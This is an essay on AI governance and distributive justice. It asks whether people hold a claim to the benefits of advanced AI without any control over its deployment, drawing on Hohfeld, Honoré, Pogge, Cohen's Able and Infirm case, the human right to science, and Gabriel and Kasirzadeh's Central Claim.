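# Claims to the Benefits of Advanced AI Without Control over Its Deployment

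## A claim to benefit and a power to decide

A claim to the benefits of advanced AI is an entitlement to gain something from AI systems, such as access to them or a share of the money they generate. Control over AI is the authority to decide what developers build, when they release it and who may use it. A person could have the claim without the control. Drawing on much older ideas about rights and property, researchers in philosophy and AI governance have recently asked whether everyone has such a claim and what it is worth to people who cannot block a developer's decisions.

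The 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the question. On February 24 Anthropic let its staff start using an early version, after a 24-hour internal review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. According to the *System Card* (2026), which reports Anthropic's safety tests, the company then decided against a general release and offered the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic used its own judgement in making this decision, which its safety policy did not require.

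Anthropic has since widened access, again on its own terms, adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. By November 2026 it was offering one underlying model under two names, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos 5.2 goes only to vetted organisations in security and the life sciences. Anthropic has not had full control over access, however. US export controls interrupted access to an earlier version, Mythos 5, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations once the government approved.

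Suppose someone does not work for Anthropic, owns no shares in it and lives in a country with no authority over it. Nobody consulted this person about the release, and no law required it. Does the company owe them anything from what the model makes possible? If so, does it also owe them a part in the next decision?

In that question, deployment covers every stage of the story: use by the developer's own staff, limited access for partners, and general release. Some laws define it more narrowly. *California SB 53* (2025), in the text archived by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Internal use falls under separate provisions, including one that requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in it. By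 the statute's definition, Anthropic deployed nothing in February. The wider meaning suits a discussion of benefits better, since a developer can gain a good deal from a model that no outsider uses.

### Claims and powers

The word "right" covers both the claim to benefit and the power to decide that the outsider might ask for, which is one reason people confuse them. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* that lawyers used the word for four different relations, and he paired each with the position of the other party.

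| What one party has | What the other party has as a result | An example with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | A customer has paid for access, and the developer must provide it |
| Privilege | No-right | The developer may keep a model to itself, and outsiders have no right that it should not |
| Power | Liability | The developer can change its licence terms, and so change what users may do |
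| Immunity | Disability | A contract fixes the price for a year, and the developer cannot raise it alone |

A right in the strict sense always corresponds to a duty that someone else owes. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off. Hohfeld thought "claim" was the best synonym for a right in this sense. A power is the ability to change legal relations by choosing to. An owner who sells a watch ends his own rights in it and creates new ones for the buyer, and a person who appoints an agent gives that agent powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which covers rights in general, gives the example of a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck. The order creates a duty that the midshipman did not have before. The midshipman may also have a valid claim to his wages, but that claim gives him no authority over where the ship sails.

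A benefit claim on AI is like the claim to wages in that somebody, perhaps the developer, has a duty to see that the holder gains. A control right is like the captain's authority, though a person usually has only part of it. The strongest control right is a veto, which lets one holder forbid a release the developer would otherwise be free to make. Votes, board seats and rights to contest a decision are weaker, since they give people some say without letting any one of them stop the release.

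Hohfeld also warned against inferring one relation from another because the same word is used for both. His example was an English judge, Lord Lindley, who inferred from a person's liberty to deal with others that everyone else has a duty not to interfere. Hohfeld replied that the liberty does not imply the duty, which might be a good idea but needs its own defence on grounds of justice and policy. By the same reasoning, a person can have a claim to benefit from AI without having a power over its deployment.

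The holder of a benefit claim may still have some powers. A creditor, for example, can forgive a debt or go to court over it without having any authority over how the debtor runs the business. A claim can also limit what a developer may decide without giving the decision to anyone else. If a developer owes everyone a benefit, it would be wrong to keep all the gains inside the company, but the developer still chooses among the plans that would satisfy the duty.

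Property law has a similar division. In his essay "Ownership" (1961), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré broke full ownership down into eleven standard incidents, meaning the rights, duties and liabilities an owner ordinarily has. One is the right to manage, which is the right to decide how a thing is used and by whom. A separate incident is the right to the income the thing earns when others use it. Others include the rights to possess the thing, to use it oneself and to sell it.

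Companies that develop AI currently decide how to develop and deploy it, and they keep the profits, subject to regulation and tax. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, calls this the private ownership model. (The companies own particular systems, since no one can own machine learning as a body of ideas.) Furendal also notes that the law already limits ownership of productive assets. Tax law gives the state part of a factory's profit but leaves management to the owner. Safety law stops the owner from running the machines in dangerous ways, and largely leaves the profit alone. These examples show that a claim to income is distinct from a claim to control, though they don't prove that people without control can keep their share of the income for long.

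People who call for the "democratisation" of AI often don't specify whether they want a share of its benefits or the power to make decisions about it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) identified four goals that people use the word for: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider participation in governing it. They gave governance the main role because the other goals can conflict and somebody has to settle the trade-offs. Anyone who wants to share only the profits has to answer this argument.

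### The Central Claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) is the most developed recent defence of a universal benefit claim. (Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the developers that such a claim would bind.) Their thesis about advanced technologies, which they call the Central Claim, is that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use." This is what they mean when they write that such technologies belong to the world. The claim is much narrower than ownership because, in Honoré's terms, it covers the use of a thing and the income from it but not its management.

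The claim is universal, so it includes people who made no direct material contribution to the technology and people outside the country where the developer works. It applies to technologies that are both transformational, meaning they change many parts of life, and beneficial, meaning they can be expected to create enormous value if people distribute and use them well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect advanced AI to qualify. If it does not, the Central Claim might not apply to it directly.

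The benefit also has to be material, and a mere opportunity is not enough. In an example from Hohfeld, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree to let go of the dish. X has a privilege to eat the salad, because he wrongs nobody by doing so, but he has no claim to it, because nobody wrongs him if he gets none. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a figure of about two billion people without internet access. When an AI model is free on a public website, these people are in much the same position as X, because they may use it but nobody has to make sure they get anything from it. The Central Claim is to goods or services that a person is actually in a position to enjoy. These may come through a government or another intermediary, or as money from redistributed AI profits. Ordinary market sales can also provide them where prices do not keep people out. Gabriel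 and Kasirzadeh describe the claim as largely "mechanism agnostic", meaning that it can be met in different ways as long as people benefit.

They distinguish the Central Claim from two neighbouring ones, that people have a right to say how the technology is governed and that somebody ought to control its risks. They call both of these claims "likely to be both true and consequential for many advanced technologies." But the five arguments in their paper, which range from human rights to the injustice of the world economy, support a claim to benefit, and the paper makes no separate case for a universal right to govern.

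An advantage of separating the claim to benefit from the power to decide is that readers can accept the Central Claim whether or not they think the public should vote on model releases. The drawback is that the claim leaves open who chooses among the many ways of satisfying it, and free access, cheap access and cash would suit different people.

### What "weak" means

A claim to benefits without control is a weak entitlement in one sense. "Weak" has at least two other senses, and switching between them can make an argument fail.

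A person can have a claim to benefit without having any control. Someone who owns ten million dollars of a company's bonds has no vote at the shareholders' meeting, but the company cannot refuse to pay them just because it has found a better use for the money.

It can mean that other considerations may outweigh the entitlement. Philosophers call such a claim pro tanto, meaning that it has weight but does not settle the matter alone. Even if a family owns and controls a house and has most of its wealth in it, the fire brigade may pull the house down to stop a fire from spreading through the town.

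It can also mean that the amount is small. A person with a single share in a large company may collect a dividend of a few cents. But that person has a vote, and the company cannot pay the other holders of the same class of share without paying this person too.

From here on, "weak" means only that an entitlement carries no control over deployment, as in the bondholder's case. The Central Claim is weak in that sense. It is also pro tanto, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh state, so a serious enough danger could justify a developer in holding a system back. On their account, how much developers or governments owe depends on factors such as unmet human rights, the size of the gains and whether others are doing their part, but they conclude that the amount is significant in almost all cases resembling the present world. Calling the entitlement weak therefore does not mean that a token payment would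 satisfy it, or that a developer may drop the duty when it becomes inconvenient.

### Three answers

The outsider who asked what Anthropic owes could get any of three replies: developers owe outsiders no share of the benefits beyond what they have agreed to provide and what the law already takes in tax; they owe everyone a share but no say over deployment; or they owe everyone both.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh introduce their subject with two older inventions, which help distinguish the replies. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. If developers owe others no share of the benefits, the Chamberlens did nothing unjust, however many people died for lack of the forceps. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh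 reject the underlying idea that inventors have a moral claim to exclusive benefit, but they allow that inventors may deserve more than other people.

In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. Estimates of the lives saved in the United States alone run from 250,000 to 350,000. Volvo made the decision after internal discussion, and drivers had no part in it. This is close to a model case for the view that developers owe people a share of a technology's benefits but no say in its deployment, and it is hard to name anything else Volvo owed the drivers.

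Those who want both therefore need a reason to treat AI differently from seat belts, and Furendal offers one. Arguments for collective ownership of AI can rest on justice, which concerns who gets the value, or on democracy, which concerns who directs the technology. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when private control of AI could concentrate economic and political power enough to threaten just and democratic institutions, which no one feared from Volvo's seat belt patent.

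The Central Claim is compatible with both of the replies that grant a share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say only that a claim to benefits carries no control, which leaves open whether people have a right to control on other grounds. A developer who cites their paper to support sharing the proceeds while keeping every decision would need a further argument that outsiders have no right to a say. The paper does not supply one, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh seem inclined to think its conclusion false.

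## Whether a share of the proceeds can be separated from control

Philosophers worked out how people might own a share of something without controlling it long before anyone proposed such a share in AI. The best-known version is the Global Resources Dividend, which Thomas Pogge proposes in *Eradicating systemic poverty* as a way to pay for ending severe poverty. Governments would keep control of the oil and other natural resources in their territory but owe the world's poor a small part of the value of any they used or sold.

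### A dividend without a vote

Pogge calls the payment a dividend because, in his view, the global poor own a stake in all limited natural resources. He compares the stake to preferred stock, which usually gives its holders priority for dividends but no vote. The poor take no part in decisions about whether or how to use a resource, but they receive a share of its economic value "if indeed the decision is to use it". That condition matters a good deal for AI, because a developer can choose not to deploy a system. The stake is also inalienable, so a poor family could not sell it.

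He suggests an initial target of at most one percent of global income. In 2005 that would have raised about $450 billion, when rich countries gave $106.5 billion in official development aid. By Pogge's figures, about $330 billion a year would have lifted everyone above a poverty line of roughly two dollars a day. The one percent is only a revenue target, and the charge itself would fall on particular resources and pollutants. A charge of $2 a barrel on crude oil would add about a nickel to the price of a gallon of petrol and, he estimates, raise more than 17 percent of the total. (The world pumped about 30 billion barrels in 2005, so the true figure was probably nearer 13 percent.)

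Pogge leaves governments in control of resources because a modest proposal has a better chance of winning support. He does not argue that the poor deserve no say. Pogge (2011), in *Allowing the poor to share the earth*, describes the dividend as a realistic step toward justice and contrasts it with the philosopher Hillel Steiner's Global Fund, which Steiner presents as a fully just regime for the planet's resources. The dividend is therefore good evidence that owning a share without control is coherent, but much weaker evidence that such a share is all anyone is owed.

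The share also has to be dependable. Affluent people use far more than a proportional share of the world's resources, and the poor get far less. Pogge (1999), in *A Global Resources Dividend*, argues that the poor could rationally accept this only if they were "effectively guaranteed" an adequate share of the benefits that others draw from the resources. A payment that the rich could stop at will would not give the poor enough reason to accept their exclusion from those resources.

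The poor in Pogge's scheme have less control over their payment than a preferred shareholder, who can spend her dividend as she likes. Pogge's dividend has to go toward basic needs, under rules that he wants economists and international lawyers to help design. It might go to a government, to poor people directly, or to development programmes run by UN agencies and charities. If nobody could use the money effectively in a particular country, Pogge would spend it elsewhere. A poor person in that country would then own an inalienable stake in the world's oil but receive nothing from it. People can give up control of a resource without giving up control of the payment, and a designer of an AI dividend could let recipients decide how to spend it by paying them cash.

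### A share of what?

In *Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend* (2005), the political theorist Tim Hayward argues that the dividend's effects are harder to predict than Pogge supposes, and that it could even hinder poverty relief. He traces these problems to an "inadequate conception of natural resources".

The country that extracts oil, for example, would owe the dividend, even though it may be poor and the countries that refine the oil, burn it and build industries on it may gain far more. Pogge expects higher world prices to pass most of the cost on to end users, but some of those users are poor too. He gives four tests for choosing which resources to charge: use should be easy to monitor, collection should be cheap, the price of basic goods should barely rise, and the charge should discourage environmentally damaging uses. These are sensible tests for a tax, but they don't establish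 what the poor own a share of. If the poor have a stake in all limited resources, it is odd that their income should depend on which ones are easy to meter.

Hayward would replace the list with "ecological space", roughly the share of the planet's capacity to supply materials and absorb waste that a population uses. If nations are to pay a redistributive resource tax at all, he thinks it should depend on how much ecological space each uses per head. A rich country that imports all its oil would then be taxed on its own consumption. Hayward's tax would still give recipients no vote over anyone's oil, so his objection doesn't refute the idea of a share without control. It does show how much the choice of share base matters, meaning the quantity that people are owed a part of.

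AI has no obvious base for calculating a share either. Suppose a developer takes in $20 billion in a year and spends all of it on research and running costs. A 10 percent share would be worth $2 billion if based on revenue and nothing if based on profit. Neither figure counts what users gain from a free version of the product. The spending may be reasonable, but the people who control the company decide on it, and so decide how much profit there is to share. A shareholder with a vote can at least oppose the budget, while someone with only a claim on profits has to rely on the terms of the claim for protection.

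### Separate reasons for control and income

Tony Honoré's list of the incidents of ownership shows that the law can separate the right to manage a thing from the right to income from it. The philosopher John Christman argued in 1994 that there is also a moral reason to treat these rights separately. He argued against the view that ownership is a single bundle of rights over a thing, so that the state infringes people's ownership whenever it limits any of those rights.

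Weithman (1995), in a review of *Distributive Justice and the Complex Structure of Ownership*, explains that Christman sorts ownership rights into two groups. Control rights are rights to use, possess, manage, modify, give up or destroy a thing. Income rights are rights to transfer goods and to gain income from them. Christman thinks the two protect different interests. Control rights protect autonomy, because people need control over their surroundings to form preferences that are authentically their own. Income depends on what other people will pay, and rights to it serve individual and social interests in how wealth is distributed.

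If Christman is right, an argument for a right to control something is not automatically an argument for a right to the income from it, or vice versa. A farmer may have a strong claim to decide what to plant and a much weaker one to keep every dollar from the crop. Christman concludes that a tax on the crop is part of how a society defines the farmer's income right, and does not take away a right the farmer already had in full.

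Taylor, in *The Theory and Practice of Self-Ownership*, similarly separates control from income in people's ownership of themselves. Taylor defends permanent rights to use one's own body and labour power, to exclude others from them and to transfer them, but not a right to the income from one's labour. Taylor argues that these control rights are coherent on their own and that libertarians' attempts to add a right to labour income fail, leaving them without grounds for opposing redistributive taxes on that income.

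Weithman doubts that Christman has drawn a clear line between income rights and control rights. One of Christman's tests is that income rights require the consent and cooperation of others and control rights do not. But the right to run a business on one's own land looks like a control right, since it is a right to use the land as one likes, yet it depends on the cooperation of others because a business cannot last long without customers.

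A duty to share benefits is much easier to separate from control when the benefit is money than when it is access to AI. A developer that owes outsiders ten percent of its revenue can pay them and run its models exactly as before. If it instead owes them cheap access to a model in every country, it has to release the model in each one and limit the price, so the duty settles part of the deployment decision. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim leaves the choice of mechanism open, so a developer could satisfy it under some plans without changing its releases, but under others only by making releases it would not have chosen.

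Weithman also thinks control rights serve more than the owner's autonomy. Houses, farmland and works of art need somebody to look after them, and society has an interest in their survival. He therefore thinks the law may forbid the owner of a great painting to destroy it, or a landowner to dump hazardous chemicals carelessly. In his view, such rules specify control rights rather than infringe them, just as taxes specify income rights.

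Autonomy is a poor reason for leaving an AI company in charge of deployment. A company has no authentic preferences to cultivate, and its founders and staff hardly need power over a system used by hundreds of millions of people to cultivate theirs. There may be better reasons, such as the developer understanding the model best, but these appeal to social interest, and on Weithman's account such reasons can also justify limits on what the developer does. Christman's division therefore helps the case for sharing the income but gives little support to a developer who wants to keep control.

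### Consent or payment

The law protects some claims without giving their holders a veto. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, pointed out that a legal system has to decide how to protect an entitlement as well as who gets it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts, and the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent by paying a value that a court or another public body sets, even if the holder would have demanded more. The law can also make an entitlement inalienable by forbidding its sale.

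One thing can have all of these protections at once. A neighbour who wants a man's house has to persuade him to sell it, the government can take it by eminent domain if it pays compensation, and a sale he agrees to while drunk is invalid. Pogge's stake also combines protections. The poor cannot sell it, and governments can use the resources without asking them but must pay to do so.

Calabresi and Melamed use the example of a town that wants a park to explain why a society might take away owners' veto over a sale. The site, Guidacres, has 1,000 parcels, each with a different owner. The town's 100,000 citizens would pay an average of $100 each for the park, or $10 million in total. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million altogether. Everyone could gain from a sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for part of the extra $2 million. If half of them insisted on $13,000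 and the rest accepted $8,000, the price would be $10.5 million, more than the citizens would pay, and the town would not get its park. Under a liability rule, a public body sets the price, so owners cannot hold out for more.

If a thousand vetoes can stop a park that would benefit everyone, giving every person on earth a veto would probably stop any AI release, even one that nearly everybody wanted. Road accidents are perhaps a closer comparison, because drivers do not know in advance whom they will injure. Calabresi and Melamed note that if people had a property entitlement against accidental injury, drivers would have to bargain beforehand with everyone they might hit. Instead, the law lets people drive and makes those at fault pay afterwards.

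The people who lose the veto bear the risk that the price is wrong. Suppose an owner says a parcel is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours have sold identical ones for $10,000. He may be bluffing or attached to the place. A court can't easily tell, so it awards what the land is worth "objectively", and he loses $2,000 if he was telling the truth. Calabresi and Melamed also recognise that some losses, such as the distress people feel at seeing others sold into slavery, have no acceptable objective price. A liability rule is unsuitable for such losses.

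A liability rule also need not leave the people it compensates better off. If a court awards the owners of Guidacres $8,000 each, they are as well off as before, and the town keeps the whole $2 million gain. An award of $9,000 each would split the gain equally. A benefit claim is a claim to something like that extra $1,000. The difference is larger with AI, because a new model may neither harm nor help a given outsider. That person would get nothing as compensation for loss, but would still be owed a share of the gain under a benefit claim. The law can take this into account when setting payments, since Calabresi and Melamed observe that accident and eminent domain awards already vary with a society's distributive goals.

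### Able and Infirm

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, introduced a two-person case in *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* (1986) that makes the value of a veto easy to see. *Are freedom and equality compatible?* (Cohen, 1995) returns to the subject in a chapter that opens with a passage from Rousseau, who held that nobody owns the earth but everyone has a claim to what it yields. In his case, Cohen instead supposes that everyone owns the earth jointly.

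Able can farm and Infirm cannot work. Each owns himself, so nobody may force Able to farm or to help Infirm. But they own the land jointly, so neither may use it without the other's agreement. Both are rational and self-interested. Cohen adds that Able cannot wait for Infirm to die and then take the land, because without a harvest Able would die at least as soon.

Suppose Able can produce 100 units of food, and he and Infirm each need 30 to live. If they fail to agree, both starve, so any deal has to give each of them at least 30. That leaves a surplus of 40 to bargain over. Because their bargaining positions are equal, they split the surplus evenly and get 50 each. Able does all the work but receives no more than Infirm, whose only contribution is agreeing to the deal.

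Now suppose that Infirm has a right to ten percent of the harvest and no veto. Able farms without asking, keeps 90 and hands over 10, and Infirm starves. A share of 30 percent would save him this year, and so would a floor of 30, a guaranteed minimum whatever the harvest. The share and the floor would give him different amounts if the harvest changed. In each pair below, the first number is what Able gets.

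| Infirm's entitlement | Harvest of 50 | Harvest of 100 | Harvest of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto | No split feeds both | 50 and 50 | 100 and 100 |
| A 10 percent share | 45 and 5 | 90 and 10 | 180 and 20 |
| A 30 percent share | 35 and 15 | 70 and 30 | 140 and 60 |
| A floor of 30 | 20 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 170 and 30 |

If Infirm gets a fixed percentage of the harvest, his portion grows with the harvest but is too small in a bad year. A guaranteed minimum protects him in a bad year, but Able then starves unless there is food from somewhere else, and Infirm gets nothing extra when the harvest doubles. Giving Infirm 30 percent of the harvest or 30 units, whichever is more, would combine the two.

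Able also decides how much to grow. If he wants only the 30 units he needs, and Infirm has a ten percent share, Able can stop at about 33 and give Infirm 3. Infirm has no complaint under the terms of his share, because he has received a tenth of what Able grew.

There is reason to doubt that Infirm should have a veto. Under joint ownership, Able has full rights over his own body and skills but cannot use them without Infirm's agreement, even to plant a row of beans. Cohen provisionally concludes that joint ownership of the world, where it is real, settles the outcome and leaves people's other rights "merely official". Able then still owns himself, but that ownership is worth very little to him.

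Cohen was arguing against the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, not defending private owners. Nozick held that people own themselves and that redistributive taxation therefore wrongly forces them to help others. He also thought that a worker with no property has no just grievance, as long as private property has not left him worse off than he would have been without it. But that worker, like Able, needs somebody's permission to use his abilities. Anyone who objects that Infirm's veto makes Able's freedom hollow should be prepared to say the same about the worker and the employer.

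The point also applies to AI. If outsiders lose their veto, the developer still has one, and people who have come to depend on a model for their work need the developer's permission to continue. The outsiders, rather than the developer, are then dependent in the way Cohen describes.

Splitting the land would not necessarily help Infirm. Suppose each man owns half outright, and Able can grow 80 on his own half and 100 on the whole. Infirm's half adds only 20 to the harvest, so Able will give him at most 20 for its use. Infirm needs 30, so he starves despite having complete control of half the world's land. His veto over all the land was valuable because Able could not live without his consent. Control over something the other side can do without is worth much less, and a country that could refuse to let a developer operate on its territory might be in the same position.

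Left-libertarians hold that people own themselves and that natural resources belong to everyone on some egalitarian terms. They can avoid Able's predicament without making him sole owner. *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* (Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, 2005) contrasts joint ownership, under which people need collective approval to use resources, with a view that lets them take resources if they pay everyone a per capita share of the value. Able could then farm without Infirm's approval. But if the bare land would rent for 40, Infirm would receive half, or 20, which still leaves him 10 short.

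Christman (1991), in *Self-ownership, equality, and the structure of property rights*, argues that the essence of self-ownership can survive alongside mechanisms that keep people's conditions equal. For the two farmers, this could mean that Able controls his body, his working day and the planting, while an income rule guarantees Infirm his 30. This seems the best arrangement so far, because Able needs nobody's permission and nobody starves as long as he grows at least 60. But the 30 is based on what Infirm needs to stay alive, not on the value of the land or any percentage he owns, so a defence of the guarantee has to explain why his need gives Able a duty.

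## Claims based on need, beneficence and the luck of birth

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give three arguments that could explain why people in Infirm's position have a claim on people in Able's. The arguments are based on human rights, the good that the owners of a technology could do with little sacrifice, and the unfairness of being born in a poor country. None of them requires the claimant to have helped make the technology.

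This section applies four tests to each argument. First, the Central Claim covers everyone, so an argument for it should cover more than the poor. Second, the argument should still hold after people escape poverty. Third, it should establish a claim, so that leaving a person with nothing wrongs that person. Showing that developers behave badly if they don't share is not enough. The fourth test is whether the argument also gives people a say over deployment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think their arguments support the Central Claim jointly, so a gap in one doesn't matter if another fills it.

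### Human rights and basic needs

The argument from human rights has three premises.

1. Everyone has a human right to the goods that a minimally decent life requires, such as adequate food, health care, shelter and education.
2. If a technology is necessary for securing those goods, or is the best feasible way of doing so, people who lack them have a claim to benefit from it.
3. Advanced AI is such a technology, or will become one.

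It follows that people who lack these goods have, or will have, a claim to benefit from advanced AI.

Few people would reject the first premise. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh start from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people owe some minimal concern to anyone facing starvation or early death from an easily preventable disease. International law recognises many more rights, including a right to paid holidays, but the argument depends only on the core ones.

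The second premise is most convincing when there is no workable alternative to the technology. After an earthquake, free access to a phone network may be the only way to get help to survivors, and in an epidemic a particular drug may be the only way to save lives. In such cases the urgency of the need overrides the owner's right to exclude others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh extend the claim to cases where technology is the best feasible option but not the only one. They need this extension because they concede that many ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for human rights.

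Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's main precedent is the mobile phone, which has helped people in low-income countries to earn a living, learn, stay healthy and cope with emergencies. They argue that it did so without the conditions donors attach to aid or the decades that institutional reform can take. AI may be harder to spread because it needs electricity, usually an internet connection, and often a nurse or teacher who can act on what it produces. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also call for more investment in the infrastructure people need to benefit from AI. In a village without power, a solar panel or a nurse's salary might do more for health than a free model, and in that case the argument supports a claim to the panel or the salary.

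Everyone has human rights, but under this argument only people who lack the basic goods have an outstanding claim on AI. Infirm would get his floor of 30 and no more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the claim ends once underlying needs are met, although what counts as a need can change. Nobody had a right to a polio vaccine in 1940, because none existed, but a government fails children today if it could vaccinate them and doesn't. If AI makes much better medicine and schooling cheap, a minimally decent life may come to include them.

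The argument does establish a claim for people below the threshold. A woman who dies because a company kept an affordable treatment from her has a complaint of her own, whatever anyone else thinks of the company. Human rights also restrict what developers may do. For example, developers may not help a government persecute its critics. But neither the claim nor the restriction gives people like her a say over deployment.

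### The right to science in international law

International law also contains a right specifically about science. Article 27 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh place these words in the article's second paragraph, but they are in the first.) The Declaration is not a treaty, but the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is, and its Article 15(1)(b) recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The Covenant binds only states that ratify it, and the United States, where Anthropic is based, has not done so.

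This legal right extends beyond basic needs. Article 15 does not limit it to people who are poor or ill. Elsewhere the Covenant recognises rights to the "continuous improvement of living conditions" and to the highest attainable standard of health, neither of which has an obvious upper limit. Shaver (2015) argues in *The Right to Science* that a separate right to science would be pointless unless it went further than the rights to health, food and education, which already cover essential medicines and clean water. Shaver also notes that the right to science always appears beside the right to culture and just after the right to education, and reads all three as concerned with the kind of life people lead as well as with their survival.

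The ceiling in Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument therefore comes from their minimal conception of human rights. They had good reason to choose it, because far more people will accept a right to food than a right to ever-improving living conditions. But it means the law gives a universal claim to benefits wider support than their argument from human rights does.

The wider right is also vaguer. Under Article 2, each state must work progressively toward fully realising the right, using the maximum of its available resources. A poor country in which few people can use AI may therefore still be complying with the treaty. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the treaty, tried to clarify states' duties in *General comment No. 25* (2020), which guides interpretation but does not bind states as the treaty does. The committee thinks states must take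 the first steps immediately or within a reasonably short time. It counts three kinds of benefit: material results such as vaccines and fertilisers, scientific knowledge itself, and science's role in forming critical citizens who can participate in a democracy.

States must prioritize their core obligations, which include ensuring access to the applications of science that are critical to health and the other Covenant rights. Shaver similarly proposes a minimum core of "essential technologies", including clean water, electricity and the internet. So the firmest part of the legal right looks much like the claim from basic needs, with an additional, looser duty to keep improving things.

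For medicines, the committee wants states to use compulsory licences when necessary. These let other firms make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent, normally in return for a payment. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the holder's protection changes from a property rule to a liability rule. The drug company can no longer stop those firms from making the drug, but the patients who benefit get no vote in the company.

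### Receiving the benefits or taking part

On a rival reading, the right to science is also a right to take part in science. The committee rejects any rigid division between scientists who produce science and a public entitled only to its results. The drafting history gives this reading some support. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) traces the right to a 1945 draft by the Inter-American Juridical Committee. That draft would have given everyone a share in the benefits of discoveries and inventions, on terms that left inventors a fair return, but it did not include a right to take part in science.

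In June 1948 the French delegate, René Cassin, asked for wording that would include even uneducated people in scientific progress. Peng-chun Chang of China instead proposed a right to "share in scientific advancement", and the UN Commission on Human Rights adopted this wording, which no longer mentioned benefits. Later that year the Cuban delegate objected that not everyone was gifted enough to take part in scientific advancement, and Cassin replied that everyone should at least be able to share in its results. Chang then said that the right had two aspects, sharing in the benefits and participating in scientific work, and proposed adding "and its benefits". The General Assembly's Third Committee adopted the paragraph unanimously. The French, Spanish and Russian versions, which are equally official, use words for "participate" where the English has "share".

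Chang was talking about doing science, which is different from deciding what other scientists do. The committee goes further and infers that everyone has a right "to take part in scientific progress and in decisions concerning its direction". It bases the right to take part in decisions on everyone's right to take part in cultural life, which it treats as including science, and on principles of participation that it finds throughout the Covenant. Hohfeld warned about this kind of step. Being free to take part in cultural life by writing a novel does not give anyone a say in which novels a publisher prints.

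The committee's practical recommendations are also more cautious than its phrase suggests. It wants public scrutiny and citizen participation for some decisions about research and the adoption of new techniques, with due respect for scientific freedom. For emerging technologies, including AI, it asks that decisions take an "inclusive perspective". The committee addresses these recommendations to governments, and they would give people a say at most. The closest it comes to a veto is its recommendation that governments and others seek indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent before conducting research that affects them or using their knowledge.

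Dreyfuss, in *Human Rights in a Technological Age*, defends a right to participate on different grounds. If people have only a right of access, they get what others chose to invent, mostly for customers who could pay, and poor countries have to rely on rich ones for essential products. In the main example, Covid-19, researchers found vaccines quickly, but the most effective ones needed a type of cold storage that only wealthy countries had, and developers largely neglected versions that clinics without it could use. The World Trade Organization took more than two years to agree on a limited waiver of patent duties for the vaccines.

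Dreyfuss proposes a right to do science, which would give states more freedom to let local people learn from existing inventions, adapt them and eventually produce their own. This right would not give anyone a vote on what Pfizer or Anthropic releases, but it may require more of a developer than a right of access would. A clinic can use a medical AI model through a website, but engineers who want to adapt it to local diseases and languages may need its weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) or at least permission to retrain it. Developers often have commercial or safety reasons to withhold both.

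### Great good at little cost

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns what the people who control a technology ought to do with the chance to help others, whether or not those others are in need. Its stricter version uses act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always do whatever brings about the best overall state of affairs. On this theory, if spreading the benefits of AI widely would produce the best results, a developer who keeps them for a few people acts wrongly.

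Many philosophers reject act consequentialism because they think it demands too much, allows sacrificing some people for the greater gain of others, and leaves too little room for rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore offer a weaker version.

1. If people can achieve something extraordinarily good at little or minor cost to themselves, they ought morally to do it.
2. Developers of an advanced technology can often do so by distributing its benefits widely.
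3. So those developers often ought to distribute the benefits widely.

An obvious objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be compared with the gain. Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion on making a model useful in poor countries, and that people there would gain $100 billion. The cost is only 2 percent of the gain, but it might also be the company's whole profit for the year. On the view that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh attribute to the philosopher Richard Miller, the absolute burden that a moral principle puts on each party matters, and a larger gain to somebody else does not offset it.

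Comparing the cost with the gain removes much of the weaker version's appeal. Suppose a teacher could provide $5 million of benefit to strangers by giving away her life savings of $50,000. Her cost is 1 percent of the gain, an even smaller share than the developer's. If that counts as minor, the principle is nearly as demanding as the theory it was meant to replace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that morality can sometimes impose substantial costs, and that good institutions could share the benefits while still securing a return for inventors. Both points are reasonable, but people who accepted the premise because it required so little of them have not agreed that morality can impose substantial costs.

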